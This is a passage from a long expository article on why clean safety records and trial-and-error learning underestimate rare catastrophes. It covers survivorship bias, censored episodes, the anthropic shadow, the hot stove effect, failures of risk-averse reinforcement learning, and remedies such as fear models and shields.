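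But the Good–Turing calculation only counts kinds of events and doesn't include the size of their losses. Unseen events add 0.1 to the average loss per event if each new kind causes a loss of 50, and 20,000 if each causes a loss of ten million, yet the log is the same in both cases. Extrapolating from severe losses already on record may give some idea of the size of worse ones, but Good–Turing doesn't use that information.

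Without its margin, the estimated missing mass can also be zero. This happens in a log of 1,000 trips that all ended in "arrived safely", because no kind of outcome occurs exactly once. The rule of three still allows a crash probability of up to 0.003.

### Rare failures in testing and training

A developer who finds no failures in random tests may not have run enough of them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of this with reinforcement learning agents. One agent, trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, let it fall about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

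Uesato and colleagues then compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. By the end of the random tests, 36 had never fallen, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them. But a more targeted search found a version over three times as robust as one picked using the random tests.

The search used the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent to predict which starting positions were dangerous, and tested those first. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 episodes. Uesato and colleagues put the improvement at a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for a simulated racing car. They acknowledge that the method assumes the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. If no earlier version ever failed in a particular way, the predictor has no examples of that failure to learn from.

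The rarity of safety-critical events also interferes with training. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that most driving data contain almost no information about these events. A learning algorithm averages over many samples to estimate how to adjust the policy. If one sample in a million is safety-critical, the other 999,999 add noise to that average without helping to estimate the adjustment.

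Liu and Feng compare this average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. If $\rho$ is the proportion of critical samples, the first average has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the second, or at least a million times if one sample in a million is critical. Their proof assumes that ordinary and critical samples produce adjustments of similar mean squared size, which they consider most plausible early in training.

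Filtering would therefore help a great deal, but someone has to decide which samples are critical. According to Liu and Feng, crashes alone are not enough, because the algorithm also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. If the data contain no critical samples, the filtered average is exactly zero.

### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

The mileage figures rest on two assumptions: that trials are independent, and that conditions stay the same. (They also assume that nobody has removed the failures from the record.)

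Log entries are not independent when many of them describe the same event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides during a drive whether to let the car continue or to intervene. In their sample log, consecutive entries show a car approaching the same object at almost the same speed. They describe independence here as "only approximate, at best".

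Suppose such a log holds 50,000 correct decisions. If they were independent, they would bound the chance of an error at 0.006%. But if the decisions came in runs of 100 from the same encounter, and the monitor gets each encounter either entirely right or entirely wrong, there were only 500 independent trials, and the bound rises a hundredfold to 0.6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another.

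The worst hazards may be the least independent. If the danger is a faulty software update that reaches every car overnight, each update is one trial, however many miles the cars drive afterwards. Thirty harmless updates give an upper bound no tighter than about 10% on the probability that an update is faulty.

Software updates also break the assumption of unchanged conditions. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software because its cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The fleet drove its 271 million miles on more than one version of the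 software.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old record carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the optimistic prior above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death.

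With 80% confidence, the new version needs about 170 million, far more than the old version originally needed. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but their only direct belief about the new one is that it is probably no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city.

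## Experience that comes only from survivors

The calculations in the previous section work only if failures stay in the record, and failures can go missing in three ways. A failure can destroy the log that would have shown it. A time limit or safety system can stop an episode before the harm happens. And a learner with one life, such as a lone robot or humanity as a whole, can observe only a past that it survived. The record looks equally clean in all three cases, but it does not support the same conclusions in each.

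### A fleet that loses its logs

Suppose a company sends out 1,000 identical machines, and each has a 1% chance every month of a loss that also destroys its log. After a year, about $1{,}000\times 0.99^{12}\approx 886$ machines remain. Their logs cover 10,632 machine-months and record no losses.

An analyst who has only these logs could apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the monthly loss rate is below 0.028%, when the true rate is 35 times that limit. Risk aversion doesn't help. If an ordinary month costs 1 and a loss costs 10,000, the true CVaR for the worst 1% of machine-months is 10,000, because all of them are losses, but the CVaR calculated from the surviving logs is 1 at every level.

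A larger fleet makes matters worse. With 100,000 machines the analyst's upper bound falls to 0.00028%, while the true rate is still 1%.

The company can recover the rate by counting the missing machines. If it knows that 1,000 went out and 886 remain, the monthly rate $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^{12}=0.886$, so

$$p=1-0.886^{1/12}\approx 1.0\%.$$

Allowing for chance in the number of losses, the 95% range is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. If the company also knows when each machine vanished, it can divide the 114 losses by the whole fleet's roughly 11,360 machine-months in service, which again gives 1.0%. A list of serial numbers is more useful for estimating this risk than ten thousand months of logs.

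The company now knows how often it loses machines, but not how to prevent the losses. The lost logs covered the last minutes before each loss, which might have revealed the cause. Thieves may also have taken some of the machines, so the company needs to find out why each one is missing.

*Survivorship bias* means treating survivors as if they were typical of the whole group. Investors do this when they judge fund managers by a database of only the funds that are still open, because funds often close after poor returns.

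Finance also has a name, the *peso problem*, for a record that is complete but misleading because a rare event has not yet occurred in it. Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976. In the early 1970s, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, which looked like a riskless profit to anyone who checked the exchange rate's history. Then Mexico let the peso float, and within weeks a dollar bought about 20 pesos, so savings in pesos lost more than a third of their dollar value. A 10% chance of such a fall each year would have justified nearly 4 extra percentage points of interest, and by the rule of three, 22 years without a devaluation cannot rule out a 10% chance.

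### Episodes that stop too early

Statisticians call an observation *right-censored* if the observer stops watching before the event of interest happens. The observer then knows only that the event comes after the stopping time. *SurvICL* (2026), a paper on predicting the time until an event, describes this as weak information about the true time. Reinforcement learning constantly produces such observations because developers put time limits on episodes.

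Suppose a developer makes 1,000 test drives and ends each after 10 minutes, although customers will drive for an hour. The chance of a crash is 0.1% per minute, so about 10 test drives end in a crash. If the developer counts the other 990 as safe, it will estimate a 1% chance of a crash per drive, but the true chance over an hour is 5.8%. With a loss of 1 for a safe drive and 10,000 for a crash, the developer's estimate of CVaR for the worst 5% of drives is about 2,000, while the true figure is 10,000.

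Dividing crashes by minutes driven removes this bias. Ten crashes in about 9,950 minutes give a crash risk of 0.1% per minute, or 5.8% for an hour. But this extrapolation assumes that the risk per minute stays constant throughout the hour. If the brakes overheat after half an hour, the test drives contain no information about it.

Common training software distinguishes the two kinds of ending. In *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface between agents and simulated environments, *termination* means that the agent reached a state that ends the episode, and *truncation* means that time ran out. After a termination, the future is worth zero. After a truncation, the algorithm should use its own estimate of what would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes confusing the two as a common mistake. If a truncation is treated as a termination,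 an agent that faces a late hazard learns as if nothing bad could happen after the time limit. Bootstrapping corrects this only if the agent's estimate accounts for the hazard, which it does not if no crash ever fed into it.

A developer can also let episodes run past their nominal limit until the rewards still left out hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, with a discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$, the discounted sum of the rewards left out after $k$ extra steps is at most $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 point, 459 extra steps bring this bound below 1 point. If the agent can lose 10,000 points in a single step, it takes 1,375 extra steps, and the developer has to know in advance that a loss this large is possible.

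### How *Arrive and Survive* restores the missing future

An algorithm can go wrong in a similar way even when its data include the failures. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports such an error in *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which trains robots to reach goals without hand-written rewards. The algorithm takes an action from a recorded run and picks a later position in that run as a goal the action led to. A network called the critic learns to distinguish such goals from goals from other runs. The policy then favors actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal.

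A fall or collision ends the run, so the algorithm can pick goals only from the steps before the failure. It always picks one, whether the robot lasted ten more steps or five hundred, so its choice of goals doesn't account for how much the failure shortened the run.

Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the *survival mass*. Draw a random number of steps $H$ to look ahead, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$ for $h$ steps, so that near steps are likelier than distant ones. The survival mass $Z$ of an action is the probability that the robot has not failed within those $H$ steps. For one recorded run with $L$ valid steps left before the failure, it is

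$$\hat Z = 1-\gamma^{L}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the survival mass $\hat Z$ is 0.096 for a run with ten steps left and 0.993 for a run with 500. Suppose that in both runs the robot spends half of its remaining time at the goal, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. The true values are then 0.048 and 0.497. Contrastive learning in effect divides each value by its survival mass, so both estimates are 0.5. Since $\hat Z$ never exceeds 1, this division can only raise estimates, and it raises them most for the runs that end soonest.

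Li and colleagues describe two results of this overestimation. Early in training, most runs are short and end in a fall. The algorithm reinforces the behaviour in those runs, so the robot may never learn anything better. A robot that does learn to reach the goal may lunge at it and fall over on arrival.

They make two corrections. During the critic's training, they weight each example by its run's $\hat Z$ so that short runs don't count too much. The critic still compares goals only in relative terms, so an action that usually ends in a fall can score as well as a safe one. They also add $\log Z$ to the score the policy uses to choose actions. The true value is the survival mass $Z$ multiplied by the share of the surviving future spent at the goal, so the logarithms add, and the theory fixes the weight of $\log Z$ at exactly 1. A small extra network estimates $Z$ from one bit of information,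 whether the robot had failed by a randomly drawn step.

The experiments covered twelve simulated tasks, with runs of up to 1,000 steps. The robots included a car, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with weakened joints. The ant and the humanoid had to walk on slippery ground. Each cell in the table gives the average without the corrections, then the average with them.

| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps before failure or time limit | Runs that reach the goal |
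|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

In Car Goal the target moves as soon as the car reaches it, so the car spends little time at the goal. The corrected method survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all twelve tasks, although in five of them it reached the goal in fewer runs. Most of the gain came from the $\log Z$ term. In a test on Humanoid Goal with smaller networks, the robot spent 14 steps at the goal without corrections, 28 with only the reweighted examples, 289 with only $\log Z$, and 297 with both.

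These are large improvements, but they depend on robots that can fall repeatedly in a simulator. The corrections make better use of recorded failures but can do nothing about failures missing from the data. The only penalty for failure is the robot's lost time at the goal, so a fall that crushes a bystander would count the same as a harmless fall at the same moment.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they left one censoring error in place. If the random step $H$ lies beyond the time limit and the robot has not fallen by then, they label the robot as having survived. For a state 50 steps before the limit, about 60% of draws of $H$ fall beyond it. If the robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step, the true survival mass for that state is 0.50, but its labels average 0.68.

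### Learning from stopped episodes

For a correction, Li and colleagues point to work that borrows a formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to occur. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) set out the formula in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the *hazard* $h(t)$, the probability that the event happens at step $t$ if it has not happened before. A run in which the event happens at step $t$, and a run that stops after step $c$ without it, have the probabilities

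$$h(t)\prod_{j<t}\big(1-h(j)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_{j\le c}\big(1-h(j)\big).$$

Training searches for the hazard that makes all the runs together most probable. A stopped run is evidence only about the steps it covered. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues and the follow-up *ChronoSRL* (2026) use the formula for the time a robot takes to reach a goal, but the same mathematics applies to the time until a fall.

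If the hazard is the same at every step, its best-fit estimate is the number of events divided by the number of steps at risk. This gave 1% a month for the fleet and 0.1% a minute for the test drives. Like other plug-in estimates, it has the weakness of being zero when the record contains no events.

The formula also assumes that the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the danger. A fixed time limit usually satisfies this assumption, but a safety system violates it by design. Suppose an automatic monitor brakes whenever a car is about to hit something, and it stops 50 drives out of 1,000. Perhaps 20 of those 50 would have ended in a crash. The data contain no crashes, so the estimated hazard is zero, and a developer who trusts the estimate might decide that the car no longer needs the monitor. A human supervisor who blocks dangerous actions keeps accidents out of the data in the same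 way.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) warns of bias in methods that wrongly assume censoring is unrelated to each case's characteristics. It corrects for this by giving more weight to cases that resemble the censored ones. Suppose the monitor stops 90 of 100 dangerous approaches, missing 10 at random, and 4 of those 10 cars crash. Counting each missed approach ten times gives an estimate of 40 crashes without the monitor, which is about right. This correction would not work with a perfect monitor, because there would be no crashes to count.

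### The anthropic shadow

An analyst can count the machines missing from a fleet, but human extinction would leave no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records are therefore misleading about the deadliest natural hazards.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, which happens within a million years with probability $P$. Humanity survives the eruption with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with an eruption in them is

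$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$ the share is 1/11, so eruptions happen 5.5 times as often as survivors find them in their past. The ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 km across struck the Earth within the last million years.

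In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the factor of 5.5 but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by it. A planet is more likely to survive if eruptions are rare, so its survival is evidence that the rate is low. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias in the surviving record.

A small calculation shows the cancellation. Suppose life on a planet has lasted eleven periods, and geologists find traces of one eruption. They initially consider two rates equally plausible, an eruption in half of all periods or in one out of eleven. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

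| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasts eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| One eruption, given that life lasted | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

Geologists who take their survival for granted use only the middle row and put about 80% on the high rate. With survival included, the low rate gets almost 99%. The odds are also 72 to 1 for someone who tosses a coin eleven times, gets one head and compares the same two rates. In general, the probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

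$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}Q^k.$$

The factor $Q^k$ is the same for every rate $P$, so once the geologists know the number of eruptions, the fact that none was fatal does not change their estimate of the rate.

Thomas considers the objection that the geologists could not have observed anything except their own survival, and replies by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, so she can clearly count its survival as evidence about the eruption rate. The people on Earth know the same facts about their planet's history, and Thomas sees no reason why knowing "I am on Earth" should change their estimate. He admits that a full defence depends on contested choices about when beliefs should match known chances.

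A more practical reason to side with Thomas is that learning from survival can lead to better decisions. Suppose a robot must cross a gorge and come back. Two bridges look alike, but one collapses in one crossing out of 1,000 and the other in 999 out of 1,000. The robot picks a bridge at random and gets across. If it learns nothing from having survived, it has no reason to prefer the same bridge for the return. But robots that reuse their bridge survive both crossings about half the time, while robots that switch survive both about once in 1,000.

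The dispute can change published estimates. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often a cosmic event might destroy every planet in our neighbourhood. They reasoned from how late the Earth formed, rather than using its survival as direct evidence, and got an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas counts all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion, essentially by the rule of three.

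### Why this does not restore deleted failures

Whether the fleet's clean logs are also evidence of a low rate depends on how the analyst got them. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

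A machine that the company picks from the fleet at the start has an 89% chance of lasting the year if the monthly loss rate is 1%, and a 1.4% chance if the rate is 30%. Its survival is therefore evidence for the lower rate, by 64 to 1. A machine that the company picks from among the survivors has lasted the year whichever rate is true, so its clean log is not evidence for either rate, and neither are 886 such logs. Likewise, a dataset gives no evidence about the crash rate if an engineer has deleted every run that ended in a crash.

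Like the geologists, a single machine examining its own log may count its own survival as evidence. But it cannot strengthen that evidence by adding the clean logs of 885 other survivors unless it also knows how many machines started.

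## How avoiding risk stops the agent from learning about it

An agent can also limit its own experience by avoiding risk. It estimates from experience how good each option is and avoids the ones that look bad. It then collects no more data on them, so its estimates of them stay the same, right or wrong, and it keeps avoiding them. For example, an agent that believes a road is dangerous takes another one and learns nothing new about the first.

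### The hot stove effect

Suppose a learner can choose between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, but the learner doesn't know this. It tries the gamble once and then keeps taking it as long as its draws average at least 1. Half of such learners draw 0 first. Their estimate of the gamble is 0, so they take the sure 1 from then on and never find out that the gamble averages more.

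The other half draw 3 and carry on, but some of them quit later, for example after three zeros in a row bring the average down to 0.75. To find out how many, compare a learner's total with what the sure option would have paid. A draw of 0 costs the learner one point of its lead and a draw of 3 adds two points, and the learner quits as soon as it falls behind. Let $q$ be the probability of ever dropping one point below the current position. After a first draw of 3, the learner quits only if it drops by one point three times over, so

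$$q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12 q^3,$$

which gives $q\approx 0.618$. About 62% of learners therefore end up rejecting the better option for good. The other 38% keep playing and their estimates settle at 1.5. In the long run nobody overestimates the gamble, because anyone who does so keeps drawing until the error disappears.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They use it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. The learner in the example aims only for the highest average, yet most such learners end up refusing a good gamble. The bias works against both risky and new options. It weakens if the learner adapts slowly, adjusts imprecisely or has a poor memory, but such a learner also stays longer with options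 that really are bad.

Risk aversion makes an agent quit a gamble sooner. Suppose the gamble pays 3 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 1. An agent that judges options by the average of their worst half should prefer the gamble, whose worst half averages 2.4. But after two draws, the worst half of what the agent has seen is just the lower draw, so a single 0 is enough to make it quit. This happens to 19% of such agents. Among agents that use the plain average, only the 10% whose first draw is 0 quit that early.

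### Learners who cut back without quitting

Learners often use a disappointing option less without dropping it. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains in this case. In the paper's main example, payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Over many learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% are negative.

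The size of the second sample explains the bias. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more payoffs with an expected value of 0 pull the estimate down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more such payoff pulls the estimate up only to −2/3, so low early estimates last longer than high ones. The bias fades as samples accumulate, and it reverses for a learner that takes more samples of the options that look worse.

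A Bayesian learner starts from a prior and allows for the size of its sample. Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are right on average, but that most learners end up below the prior mean. In one simulation, half of the options had a true mean above zero and half below, yet 53.4% of the learners believed that theirs was below zero. With noisier payoffs, the figure was 57.7%. The average stays correct because the optimistic learners, though fewer, hold more extreme beliefs. The pessimistic learners have less data and so stay closer to their prior.

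### Dangers the agent has never met

Denrell's result that most learners are too pessimistic applies when payoffs are spread evenly around their mean. Rare catastrophes make the spread very lopsided, and most learners are then too optimistic.

Suppose a learner earns 1 point for an ordinary trip on a road and loses 10,000 points in a crash, which happens once in 1,000 trips. The road's true average is about −9 points per trip. The learner takes ten trips, then another 100 if its average so far is positive, or one more if it is negative.

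| What happened | Share of learners | Typical estimate of the road's average |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the first ten trips | 1% | −908 |
| Crash only later | 9% | −90 |
| No crash | 90% | 1 |
| All learners together | 100% | −17 |

The average estimate is almost twice as bad as the truth, as the hot stove effect would suggest. But nine out of ten learners have never crashed and rate the road as perfectly good. Greater risk aversion makes no difference to them because their records contain no loss to weight, and it would add little for the learners who crashed early, since they already avoid the road.

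In the hot stove effect, the lasting errors are excessive fears. A learner that is too confident about an option keeps choosing it until a bad outcome corrects the error. This does little harm when the payoffs are 0 and 3, but in the road example the agent loses 10,000 points, and in a true catastrophe it may not survive to use what it learned. Risk aversion therefore makes an agent cautious only about dangers that it has met or overestimated.

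Caution can even steer the agent towards catastrophes it has not yet experienced. The less the agent has used a road, the less likely it is to have recorded a crash there, so an agent that looks for roads without recorded crashes will tend to find roads it has hardly used.

### Blindness to success

In the hot stove effect, the agent never collects the data that would correct its mistake. Risk-averse training can also fail when the agent has collected the right data, because the algorithm discards it. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*, and it explains why the standard CVaR method failed in their Guarded Maze.

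The method is a *policy gradient*, which means that it repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that seems to improve the results. From a batch of $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$, it computes the adjustment

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i).$$

Here $\hat q$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch, and $\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$ is the change that would make the actions of episode $i$ more likely. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is negative for any episode with a return below $\hat q$, so the update makes the actions in those episodes less likely. Episodes with returns above $\hat q$ have no effect on the update.

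The adjustment is zero if the worst episodes all have the same return, because then $R_i=\hat q$ for every one of them. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a *β-tail barrier* if its worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes all score the same. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the algorithm usually gets only identical bad episodes and has nothing to learn from. The probability that it escapes within $n$ training steps is at most

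$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With batches of 400 episodes, $\alpha=5\%$ and a barrier of 25%, the probability of escaping within a million steps is less than one in ten million.

In the maze, the agent at first reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. It soon learned to avoid the short path. Long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% of a batch, but none was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten training steps, the worst episodes in most batches were all ones in which the agent met no guard and didn't reach the target, each with a return of −32, and learning then stopped. The agent had not learned to take the safe, long path, although it kept producing examples of it.

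Larger batches do not solve the problem, and starting with ordinary training only taught the agent to take the short path. Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes. *Soft risk* begins training with $\alpha=100\%$, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training. A *cross-entropy sampler* learns which conditions produce the worst returns and makes them more common in training. In the maze, the sampler raised both the chance of a guard and the payment.

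Neither change was enough alone. With only the sampler, the agent still did not learn about the long path. With only soft risk, it learned about the long path but preferred the short one, and it had stopped trying the long path by the time the risk level tightened. With both, it learned to walk around the guard. In a driving game in which the car ahead brakes hard in 0.2% of its moves, the combination reduced the CVaR cost by 28%, while the standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than training that ignored risk.

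The sampler could make guards more common because the experimenters let it control the guards' frequency and price. It cannot do this for a hazard that nobody has put into the training environment.

### Newer remedies for the same fault

Later methods try to do without that control. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) also point out that soft risk can leave the agent stuck with the risk-neutral policy if the two objectives call for very different behaviour. Their method keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. If the cap is 0, returns of −32, −5 and 40 become −32, −5 and 0. The capped returns still show that the last episode went better than the first, but the agent gains nothing from raising a return above the cap.

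Mead and colleagues prove that the best policy under the cap is also the best for CVaR if the cap equals the best policy's value-at-risk. Nobody knows that value in advance, so they estimate it from the returns so far. They also set a minimum for the cap, just above the score of a policy that does nothing. Without this minimum, an agent that stood still in the maze could have a cap of −32, every episode would count as −32, and learning would stop again.

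*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds the average of all the quantiles in the tail to the usual CVaR objective as a separate term. That average equals CVaR, so mathematically the term changes nothing, but an algorithm can learn quantiles step by step from all the data, including good episodes. The method needed far fewer episodes to learn than the standard one.

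In *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, Kim and Min (2026) randomly vary the agent's attitude to risk between episodes so that it sometimes takes more risks. They tested this on a grid where reaching the goal earns about 50 points, hitting an obstacle loses about 50, and 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. In the worst tenth of episodes, their agent's average return was −55.8, compared with −58.4 for a risk-neutral agent and −53.3 for the best possible policy.

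Those agents had a head start from a risk-neutral policy. When Kim and Min removed it, the agents got stuck on poor routes, even with varying risk sensitivity. So the cautious agents depended on what a risk-neutral policy had already learned. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, a similar head start did not work at all.

These methods make risk-averse agents less cautious, which helps because an agent that doesn't explore learns little. But none of them adds examples of accidents that are missing from the data.

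### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

Denrell and March count a poor memory as some protection against the hot stove effect, because a forgetful learner retries options that went badly. But retrying is dangerous when the bad outcome was a catastrophe. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) found that agents repeatedly forget catastrophes and return to them.

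They studied *deep Q-networks* (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the return from each action. A DQN trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps, and a car crashes once and then avoids the spot. A million steps later, the crash drops out of the buffer, and nothing in the training data keeps the estimate for that spot low. Because all estimates share the same network, training on other places can raise it until the car goes back. Keeping all past experience only slows this down, since crashes become a shrinking share of the training samples. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table does not have this problem.

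Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more points the higher it stands, but it falls off if it goes too far to the right. The solution is to move left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it began to move right all the time and kept falling off.

Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model* $F$, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After every catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a separate danger buffer and never deletes them. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this buffer and half from safe states. The agent then learns from the target

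$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q(s',a')$ the estimated return from taking action $a'$ there, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of this caution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, a perfectly accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$.

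In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, a warning five steps ahead came too late to save the pole, and the method worked reliably only when the fear model looked 20 steps ahead. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the agents scored higher in all three, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. Simply replaying old catastrophes more often did not help in the toy tasks.

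These are small experiments from 2018 with an algorithm of that time, so they show how forgetting happens but not how often it affects current systems. A human supervisor who blocks every dangerous action can also cause forgetting. The fear model cannot learn until an accident happens, because its danger buffer is empty before then.

### A shield that needs one catastrophe

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduces ShieldPPO, which uses a table to prevent forgetting. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, ShieldPPO stores the state and the action in the table, and the agent can never take that action in that state again. The rest of the method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm.

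They tested it on a grid where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, but lava can appear in roughly $2\times10^{25}$ arrangements. The agent sees only a label for the current arrangement (the rarest ones share a label), not the lava itself, so it learns nothing about one arrangement from experience with another.

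ShieldPPO was the only method that consistently found the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. The risk-averse agent made the fewest mistakes because it learned to hardly move. Shperberg and colleagues ran it at two levels of risk aversion and got the same result. Ordinary PPO mostly stopped moving too, probably because it received the 1,000-point penalty several times for the same mistakes.

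Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes strong assumptions. A table works only if the agent returns to exactly the same state, which a real car practically never does. Someone also has to tell the agent which action was fatal, and that action may have come long before the crash. The researchers suggest that accident investigators could identify it, as they do in aviation.

Even when these assumptions hold, every catastrophe has to happen once before the shield can block it. Ten agents sharing a table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. If 10,000 cars each face 50 possible fatal mistakes, separate tables allow up to 500,000 fatal accidents, while a shared table that updates every car at once allows 50. But the table never records a mistake that destroys the whole fleet at once.

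## Why trial and error alone cannot be made safe

A better algorithm than ShieldPPO might lead to fewer catastrophes, but no algorithm that learns only by trying actions can be guaranteed to avoid them all. Before the agent first tries an action, its data are equally consistent with the action being disastrous or wonderful.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a high reward at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns a low one. The agent can never leave either place, and it cannot tell from anything it observes beforehand which action leads where.

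Suppose the agent gets 1 point per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and spends 1,000 steps in whichever it reaches. Let $p$ be the probability that its algorithm picks the left-hand action. The algorithm has no evidence about which side Heaven is on, so $p$ is the same in both cases. On average, the agent loses $1{,}000p$ points if Heaven is on the right and $1{,}000(1-p)$ if it is on the left. These losses add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more.

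This shortfall is called *regret*, the total reward of the best policy minus the agent's own. Learning theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per step falls to zero as the run gets longer. Here the average never falls to zero, because both losses grow in proportion to the length of the run. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two worlds. In one, action *a* earns a point every time and action *b* leads to a trap that gives no reward. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these worlds.

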